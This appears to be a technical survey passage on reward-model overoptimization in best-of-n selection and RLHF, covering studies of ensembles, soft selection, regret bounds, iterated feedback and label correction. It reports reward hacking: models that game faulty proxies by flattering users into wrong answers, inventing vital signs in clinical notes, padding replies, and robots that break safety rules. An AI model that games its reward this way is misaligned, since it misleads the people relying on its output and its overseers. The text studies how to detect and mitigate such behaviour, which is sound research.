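*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how selection goes wrong, using a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposes $n$ short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the next five control steps for each proposal and scores it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot then carries out the best-scoring proposal.

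The researchers added known errors to the scoring simulator but not to the simulated world in which the robot acts. One version misplaced objects by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters along each axis. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. An error-free copy of the simulator supplied the gold reward, so any gap between the two scores came from the added errors. They ran 60 tasks ten times for each setting, with $n$ from 1 to 75.

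| Setting | $n$ | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, exact simulator | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All tasks, faulty simulators | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Soda handover, misplaced objects | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
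| Banana placement, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

The researchers chose the last four rows because they show the effect, so their large changes may not be typical. The soda and banana rows have ten episodes per value of $n$, so the soda result is a drop from five successes to one. The obstacle tasks partly recovered at $n = 75$. Averaged over all tasks and all three errors, best-of-75 was still slightly better than no selection. The errors eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completions and four fifths of the possible reduction in violations.

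The evidence about the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for a fall in true quality. For the runs with misplaced objects, Khattar and colleagues saved all 75 proposals at each decision and replayed the choice using only the first $n$. The replay excluded every proposal that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, so any unsafe choice was one the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe. Such choices rose from 95 at $n = 5$ to 161 at $n = 75$ across the same decisions. With more proposals to choose from, the top-scoring proposal was more often one that the simulator had overrated.

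Robot control also applies best-of-n much more often than a chatbot would, with up to 40 selections in an episode of up to 200 control steps. Best-of-75 moves a single decision by at most 3.3 nats, but the total over 40 decisions can reach 133 nats, as in blockwise best-of-n. Small errors in each choice can accumulate, so the results are weak evidence of the value of $n$ at which ordinary best-of-n would start to do harm.

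### How far the training data can support optimization

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data size. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the attainable gain in gold reward grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$ for $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats.

They derive it in a simplified world. Every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$, and the base policy picks among suitable answers without regard to reward. Nobody knows in advance which prompts will come up, so the comparisons cannot be tailored to them. Every policy then satisfies

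$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ part is the ceiling from the section on the two methods' distributions. The $M$ part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data contain no information about the others, whose expected reward is the average. No policy can do better than find the best suitable answer among those compared. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are suitable, and the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a bell curve is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.

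The second half of the argument shows that a policy can come close to this limit. Take $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which uses about $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, draw up to $e^K$ of the suitable responses in the ranking and return the highest. This is a form of best-of-n, and it stays within the budget of $K$ nats. For large budgets its gain approaches

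$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

Because $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about $\sqrt2$ when data is the limiting factor. Ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same growth when labels are noisy.

A factor of $\sqrt2$ in reward is small, but it corresponds to a wide range of $n$. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the lower limit stops growing at 6.7 nats (about 2,100 draws) and the upper one at 13.3 nats (about 1.6 million draws). The theory explains why more optimization eventually stops helping, but a developer can't use it to decide where to stop.

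The proof by Aouad and colleagues also predicts that gold reward levels off rather than falls. Its proxy is the average gold reward of a response given all the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward therefore always equals its expected gold reward, so raising one can't lower the other. This proxy cannot be overoptimized, although Aouad and colleagues warn that too large a KL budget risks overoptimization. A fitted reward model has no such guarantee, and its errors on the responses it ranks highest can make quality fall.

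Their experiment uses much larger models than the one from 2022:

1. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which the team arranged into 300 pairs per prompt.
2. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters picked the better response in each pair.
3. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.
4. The team drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for $n$ up to 8,192 (8.0 nats), and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached.

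They then fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the peaks, leaving both constants free. For proxies trained on noiseless labels, the function explained 97% to 99% of the variation between data sizes. Drawing the labels at random according to the gold scores flipped about a third of them, and the function then explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

These fits are excellent, but they mainly rule out faster growth. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, a straight line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt M$ explained only 80.3%. The first two are hard to distinguish because $\sqrt{\log M}$ is nearly linear in $\log M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the two functions agree at both ends of that range, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. In the noiseless tests, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the two larger proxies better than $\log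 M$ did, but with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

The 12% gain from ten times as much data, mentioned earlier, is for a free constant $a$ of zero, and would be larger if $a$ were negative. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with $M$, from two to 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having more kinds of prompts.

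The fits use only the height of each peak, so they test the part of the law that involves data but not the part that involves $K$. Aouad and colleagues also plot full best-of-n curves for four data sizes, but they do not measure any decline after the peaks. Their results are therefore compatible with either a fall like the one found in 2022 or a plateau.

They repeated the fits with the tilted distribution, which they describe as an idealized form of KL-regularized RL. They computed it by reweighting the 8,192 stored responses to each prompt by the exponential of the scaled proxy score. The fits were almost identical to those for best-of-n, at 97.2% and 97.0% for the largest proxy. This is expected, since both methods only reweight the base policy's answers by their proxy scores. As the KL penalty shrinks toward zero, the tilted distribution puts all its weight on the top-scoring response,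 which best-of-8,192 also returns.

This is the closest recent test of two methods against the same proxy, but Aouad and colleagues didn't train a network on the reward, leaving policy training to future work. Unlike a policy trained with PPO, the tilted policy can't develop irrelevant behaviors or produce answers outside the stored sample.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers who see a policy exploiting its reward model can collect new comparisons on that policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict how much this would help. They assumed that the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and that the distances $d$ covered in the rounds add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gold reward is

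$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac dk\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The gain over a single round of the same total length is $\beta d\log k$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. They take this to mean that new rounds repair failures outside the training range but not the loss from noise.

The formula has a further consequence for the peak. Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak moves $k$ times as far out in $d$, or $k^2$ times in nats, and becomes $k$ times as high. With the made-up coefficients used earlier, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

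| Rounds | Gold reward at 16 nats | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 2.03 | 66 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 3.04 | 148 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 4.06 | 263 |

Each round helps less than the one before at a fixed distance, but adds the same amount at the peak. Neither pattern can continue forever, because the formula's slope is infinite at the origin and dividing a fixed distance into ever smaller rounds would give unlimited reward. Gao and colleagues say the prediction can hold only up to some maximum $k$ and its assumptions need testing.

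In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using PPO, with a new reward model in each round. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the main proxy reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold scores. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

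In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL for every method of combining data that restarted from the base policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, with most of the improvement coming by the third, but some overoptimization remained.

The best recipe trained each reward model on all comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the base policy every time. Training only on the newest comparisons also improved on the first round without using more data, so fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers helped by themselves. A larger total helped further. With the smaller proxies, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one.

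The slowing improvement does not support the $\log k$ term, because the best recipe breaks both of Gao and colleagues' assumptions, that distance adds up across rounds and that the coefficients stay fixed. The policy restarts from the base policy each round, so it carries over no distance from earlier rounds. The proxy improves between rounds, which changes the coefficients.

Wolf and colleagues got the worst results when they continued each round from the previous round's policy, a method much closer to the procedure in the prediction. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, which leaves PPO with fewer alternatives to learn from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy worked better, but the runs that had overoptimized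 most strongly still did not recover.

Even this failure doesn't refute the formula, which also predicts losses when each round goes too far. Every round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, whether or not quality had already peaked. With the coefficients above, a round that covers a distance of 12 ends slightly below where it started, and four such rounds lose four times as much. A fair test would stop each round near its peak, continue from that policy, and fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each round. The $\log k$ term remains an untested extrapolation until someone runs such a test.

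### Both methods against one proxy

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 run both best-of-n and a trained policy against the same proxy and track gold reward past the peak for both. An earlier test by Amini and colleagues came fairly close. It scored both methods' summaries with a separate reward model, but used only one value of $n$ and one PPO penalty. The evidence for a difference between the two curves therefore still comes mostly from the original experiment.

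Results for one method can't substitute for results for the other, even when the proxy is excellent. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a proxy which ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, because it picks the same answer from any batch as the gold reward would. The paper contrasts this with policy-gradient training, where a proxy's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy.

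The three-answer example shows one reason. The base policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 2. One proxy gives them exactly these scores, and another gives them 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Best-of-4 gets an average gold reward of 1.62 with either proxy. The tilt with a penalty weight of 1 gets 1.45 with the first proxy but only 0.82 with the second, barely above the base policy's 0.75. A weaker penalty would fix this on a single prompt. But if the proxy compresses its scores on some prompts and not on others, no single penalty fixes it on all of them, and a best-of-n test would not reveal the problem.

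## What delays the fall under each method

In an earlier experiment, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) optimized the same proxies with both best-of-n and PPO. Their paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one. Separately trained models should make different mistakes, so an answer that one model overrates should get ordinary scores from the rest.

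### Several reward models instead of one

Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same comparisons from the same pretrained model. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking their mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. These made-up scores show the difference:

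| | Sound answer | One model overrates it | All five overrate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 4.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| Lowest | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 0.62 | 2.00 |

The mean still scores the second answer above the sound one. The other two rules are *conservative*, meaning that they lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. None of the three rules helps with the third answer.

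The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the main proxies had 44 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. They ran best-of-n up to 12,500 draws (8.4 nats) and PPO for 3,000 steps.

Under best-of-n, gold reward never declined with either conservative rule, with or without flipped labels. With the mean, it declined only when the labels were noisy. At 12,500 draws, the ensembles' gold reward was about 30% above the average single proxy's with clean labels and about 75% above it with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%). These gains were measured at the end of the run, so they probably include reward that the single proxies had lost by then. A developer who used a single proxy at its best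 $n$ would gain less from switching to an ensemble.

Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and it then greatly reduced gold reward. If the penalty acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, the ensemble may have moved the peak in gold reward further from the initial policy, and the small penalty may have stopped the policy before it reached that peak.

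One likely reason PPO needed the extra penalty is that it can learn to write answers that all five proxies overrate, while best-of-n can only select such answers if the base policy already produces them. Coste and colleagues do not establish the cause.

The ensembles also helped with larger proxies and more training data, so their benefit adds to that of scaling up. They require more computation, since every answer needs five scores. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces that computation by using a single network with three scoring layers. Its tests used PPO, with a policy and proxies of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. An ordinary proxy reproduced the usual rise and fall in gold reward, and the researchers report that the three-layer version counteracts it.

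### Mistakes that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tested ensembles under both methods but were less optimistic about them. They used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model, and they varied how much each ensemble's members had in common. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

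The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. They differed much more on the answers that optimization favors. Two models with different pretraining selected different best-of-16 answers more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue. Models with the same pretraining as the selecting model scored its chosen answers higher than other models did, which suggests that they make some of the same errors. The models' rankings agreed less and less during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak KL penalty.

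An ensemble of models with different pretraining was therefore more robust than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both were better than a single model. Coste and colleagues had used ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Ensemble scores also need to be combined carefully, because training on comparisons doesn't fix a reward model's zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If one member adds five points to every answer on some prompt, taking the lowest score effectively drops that member for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small training term that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero. They still found that taking the lowest score worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation.

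Even in the best ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. In one example, every member of the ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

This qualifies the clean result that Coste and colleagues obtained for best-of-n. In their setup the gold model defined quality, so if it scored long answers higher and the proxies learned to do the same, that would not count as an error. Human preference data can contain a similar bias, and every model trained on the data can learn it.

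Under best-of-n, an ensemble only changes which answers rank highest, so it delays the fall only if the new top answers are better.

### Softer selection

Another option is to keep the proxy but rely on it less, as soft best-of-n (described earlier) does. Raising its temperature $\lambda$ reduces the influence of the proxy scores. As $n$ grows, its output distribution approaches a fixed tilt toward high proxy scores, so true quality levels off, whereas ordinary best-of-n keeps moving toward the top of the proxy ranking.

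In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues study this method together with their own, best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting, $\mu$. It draws a number $k$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$ and returns the best of $k+1$ answers. Averaging the best-of-n density over the possible values of $k$ gives the density of the winner's proxy quantile:

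$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}\,(k+1)\,u^k = (1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

The density is highest at $u = 1$, where it equals $\mu + 1$, the average number of draws. An answer can therefore become at most $\mu + 1$ times as likely as it was, just as best-of-n can make it at most $n$ times as likely.

Best-of-Poisson is a cheap way to imitate the tilt on the proxy quantile, but it doesn't protect against overoptimization. In the example with a faulty top 1%, that tilt declined almost exactly as best-of-n did. The protection has to come from choosing $\mu$, $n$ or $\lambda$ well, which is the purpose of a procedure called HedgeTune:

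1. Collect answers with both a proxy score and a true score.
2. Convert each proxy score to its quantile.
3. For a given setting, use the labeled answers to estimate the slope of the average true reward.
4. Search for the setting at which the slope is zero. For best-of-n, round it to a whole number.

With $g(u)$ again as the average true reward at proxy quantile $u$, the condition in step 4 for best-of-n is

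$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor $1 + n\log u$ is positive when $u$ is above $e^{-1/n}$, which is 0.905 for $n = 10$ and 0.984 for $n = 64$. Increasing $n$ slightly makes answers above this quantile more likely and answers below it less likely, and at the peak the two effects on true reward cancel. In the faulty-top example, they cancel at $n \approx 9.5$, which is consistent with the tie between 9 and 10 draws.

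### How inevitable is the decline?

Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem for methods where a stronger setting always shifts weight toward higher proxy scores, such as best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. Under their theorem, the average of any bounded, non-negative true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as the setting gets stronger. Although they call reward hacking inevitable, the theorem allows steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or steady decline.

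As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers with proxy quantiles between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 for all the others. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

$$G_n = 0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n,$$

which is 0.40 for a single draw, 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and nearly 1 for best-of-10,000. The curve turns twice. The claim does hold if $g$ itself turns at most once, and a decline is then inevitable, given enough draws, whenever $g$ is falling at the very top of the ranking.

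A curve with several turning points gives step 4 of HedgeTune several solutions. In this example, one is the small peak near three draws and another is the bottom of the dip near 45. Plotting the whole estimated curve would reveal the problem.

The larger practical obstacle is getting the data, because the labels must come from people, a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Randomly chosen answers also provide little information about the part of the ranking that matters most at large $n$, since a sample of 1,000 contains, on average, only one from the top 0.1%.

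Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments with plenty of labels. In the first, they took 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt and made true reward fall as the proxy score rose within the top few percent. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n at its best temperature got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws on. In the second, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies in the setup of Coste and colleagues and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak for all three methods when gold reward rose and then fell, but if optimizing the proxy lowered gold reward from the start, the best setting was to ignore the proxy. They did not test any policy trained by reinforcement learning.

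### What the regret bounds add

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, ask when soft selection should beat ordinary best-of-n. They measure *regret*, the average true reward that a method loses compared with always giving the best possible answer. For soft best-of-n with temperature $\lambda$ and rewards between 0 and $R$, they prove that regret is at most

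$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\,\big(\sqrt{C_{\text{proxy}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{true}}}\big) \;+\; R\sqrt{2\log\!\Big(1+\frac{C_{\text{proxy}}-1}{n}\Big)} \;+\; \lambda\log C_{\text{true}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 divided by the base policy's probability of giving a response with the top proxy score, and $C_{\text{true}}$ is the same quantity for true reward. $\varepsilon_\lambda$ is an average of the proxy's squared error that gives large errors more weight as $\lambda$ falls. In the limit of ordinary best-of-n, $\varepsilon_\lambda$ becomes the largest squared error on any response, and the last term, $\lambda\log C_{\text{true}}$, disappears. Softer selection therefore has a smaller error term but adds $\lambda\log C_{\text{true}}$. When the proxy's worst errors are much larger than its typical ones, some temperature gives a smaller bound than best-of-n does.

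This compares upper limits on regret, so the method with the lower limit may still have the higher regret. The limits are also very loose for long text. If the top response has a probability of $10^{-30}$, then $\sqrt{C_{\text{proxy}}}$ is $10^{15}$, and the first term is below $R$ only if the proxy is practically perfect. In the best-of-$n$ limit, $n$ appears only in the second term, which shrinks as $n$ grows, so the limit cannot explain why more draws make answers worse.

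One experiment used answers from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to prompts from a safety test set, with a language-model judge providing the true reward. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large $n$, and softer selection reduced the fall. Softer selection was much less necessary with a strong reward model. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning.

### Pessimism about rare answers

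*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) measures success by expected true reward and assumes that the proxy has a small mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the base policy's answers. Such a proxy can still make large errors on rare answers. Suppose it is exactly right except on one answer in a thousand, where it gives the top score of 1 but the true reward is 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.001, yet best-of-1,000 returns one of these misjudged answers 63% of the time.

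A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows what controls this loss. For any policy $\pi$, proxy $\hat r$ and true reward $r^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\,|\hat r - r^*| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, so the right side is $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, which grows roughly like $\sqrt{n/2}$. More draws improve the chance of finding a good answer but weaken the guarantee that a high score means a good answer. Sriraman and Block report that Huang and colleagues show best-of-n is suboptimal in this setting and exploits the proxy's errors at large $n$.

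Their correction penalizes the chi-squared divergence directly. Maximizing expected proxy reward minus such a penalty gives a policy of the form

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\max\big(0,\ \hat r(y)-\tau\big),$$

where the strength of the penalty sets the threshold $\tau$. An answer's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold, where the tilt's weight would grow exponentially. Extra draws only help to approximate this fixed target more closely, so they no longer push the policy further into the range where the proxy fails.

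The corrected method has worked less well in practice than in theory. Sriraman and Block point out that in the original experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ mostly did better, or did as well with fewer draws. According to the original analysis, tuned best-of-n is optimal when rewards take only two values, such as right and wrong.

### Optimal for a different goal

The 2026 reply and the earlier proof, both co-written by Block, are consistent. The reply finds tuned best-of-n optimal because it measures success by true win rate and the proxy's error by how many pairs it misranks.

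Best-of-n can achieve a high win rate against the base policy but a low true reward. Suppose the best 1% of the base policy's answers have a true reward of 1 and the rest have slightly different rewards between 0 and 0.01. A proxy ranks everything correctly, except that it swaps the best 1% with the next-best 1%, which misorders only one pair in 5,000. With a very large $n$, best-of-n returns an answer just below the true top 1%. That answer beats 99% of the base policy's answers, so the win rate is 99%. But its true reward is at most 0.01, while best-of-n with a perfect proxy would return an answer worth 1.

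This outcome should satisfy a developer who trusts only comparisons between answers, but one who trusts the numerical rewards should consider it a disaster. Trusting only comparisons is less appropriate when a rare good answer is worth far more than an ordinary one.

Since best-of-n still needs a well-chosen $n$ under this goal, Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that penalizes a policy for making any answer more than $M$ times as likely as the base policy does, for a chosen $M$. Banning such increases outright would give the quantilizer described earlier, which samples evenly from the top $1/M$ of answers. They prove that their variant is optimal for win rate and does not get worse as the number of draws grows. They show that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse by win rate.

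### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Chi-squared regularization limits how far the whole distribution moves, whether or not the proxy is wrong about a particular answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize individual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on answers that the base policy wrote to training prompts. The network's prediction error is small on familiar kinds of text and large on unfamiliar ones. At selection time, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each answer's proxy score. It needs no human labels. Its name, *caution*, refers to curiosity, an older technique that rewards an agent for finding situations where such predictions fail.

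The base policy was Llama 3.2 3B, and true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and also tested it on harder math and on a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best $n$ and then at $n = 512$:

| Test | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
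| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution made the decline smaller in every test and also raised the peak on GSM8K. However, picking the most familiar answer regardless of its reward (middle column) beat the reward model on all three tests and beat the combination on two. On those two tests, caution seems to have helped largely by counteracting a poor proxy.

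The choice of activations also matters. When the predictor learned to imitate a random network instead of the reward model, the best accuracy at $n = 512$ on GSM8K was 74.9%, while caution reached 81.0% in the same comparison. Yu and colleagues tested only best-of-n. The result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because a policy trained against the familiarity penalty might learn to evade it.

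### Correcting the reward before training

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (October 2026) uses a small number of true labels to repair the proxy before the policy optimizes it in training, and examines which answers to label. Labeling the base policy's ordinary answers seldom helps, because they rarely contain the errors that training will exploit.

Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the corrected proxy and $\rho$ the distribution from which the labeled answers come. If training reaches the exact tilt for $r$ with penalty weight $\beta$, its shortfall on the KL-regularized objective for true reward is at most

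$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\;\cdot\;\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\rho(y)}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r),$$

where the policies $\pi_t$ are the tilts for all mixtures of $r$ and $h$. The middle factor is large if training could make an answer common that the labeling would rarely reach.

*Envelope sampling* chooses $\rho$ to keep that factor as small as possible in the worst case. For every answer, it takes the highest probability that the answer could have after training under any plausible reward, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. A plausible reward differs from the current proxy by no more than set amounts. The result depends only on the tilt for the *uncorrected* proxy and gives extra weight to that policy's rarer answers. One way to sample from it is to train a policy on the faulty proxy, draw answers from that policy, and reject some at random. This takes an extra training run,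 but nobody has to deploy the resulting policy.

The final target is still a tilt of the same base policy with the same penalty weight. Only the reward in the exponent changes:

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{j(y)/\beta} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

up to normalization, where $j$ is the original proxy. Small corrections can have large effects. With $\beta = 0.25$, lowering an answer's score by one point makes it about 55 times less likely relative to answers whose scores stay the same.

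In a controlled test with that penalty weight, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The test allowed only two answers per question, the correct one and the user's, so the tilt could be computed exactly. The base policy was wrong 3.1% of the time, and the tilt for the uncorrected judge was wrong 37.7% of the time. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the base policy's own answers left the error above 33%, because 97% of those labels were on correct answers. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error fell to 2.1%.

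The second test trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge scored completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the true reward in place of a physician. Another model rewrote the judge's scoring criteria after seeing eight labeled notes.

| | Three or more invented vital signs | True reward |
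|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on base-policy notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage but hardly raised true reward above the untrained model's level. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the original proxy, which the authors concede usually cannot be verified.

Neither test used PPO or best-of-n. A corrected proxy could also rank best-of-n candidates, and it might help most at large $n$, where overrated answers are likely to be selected.
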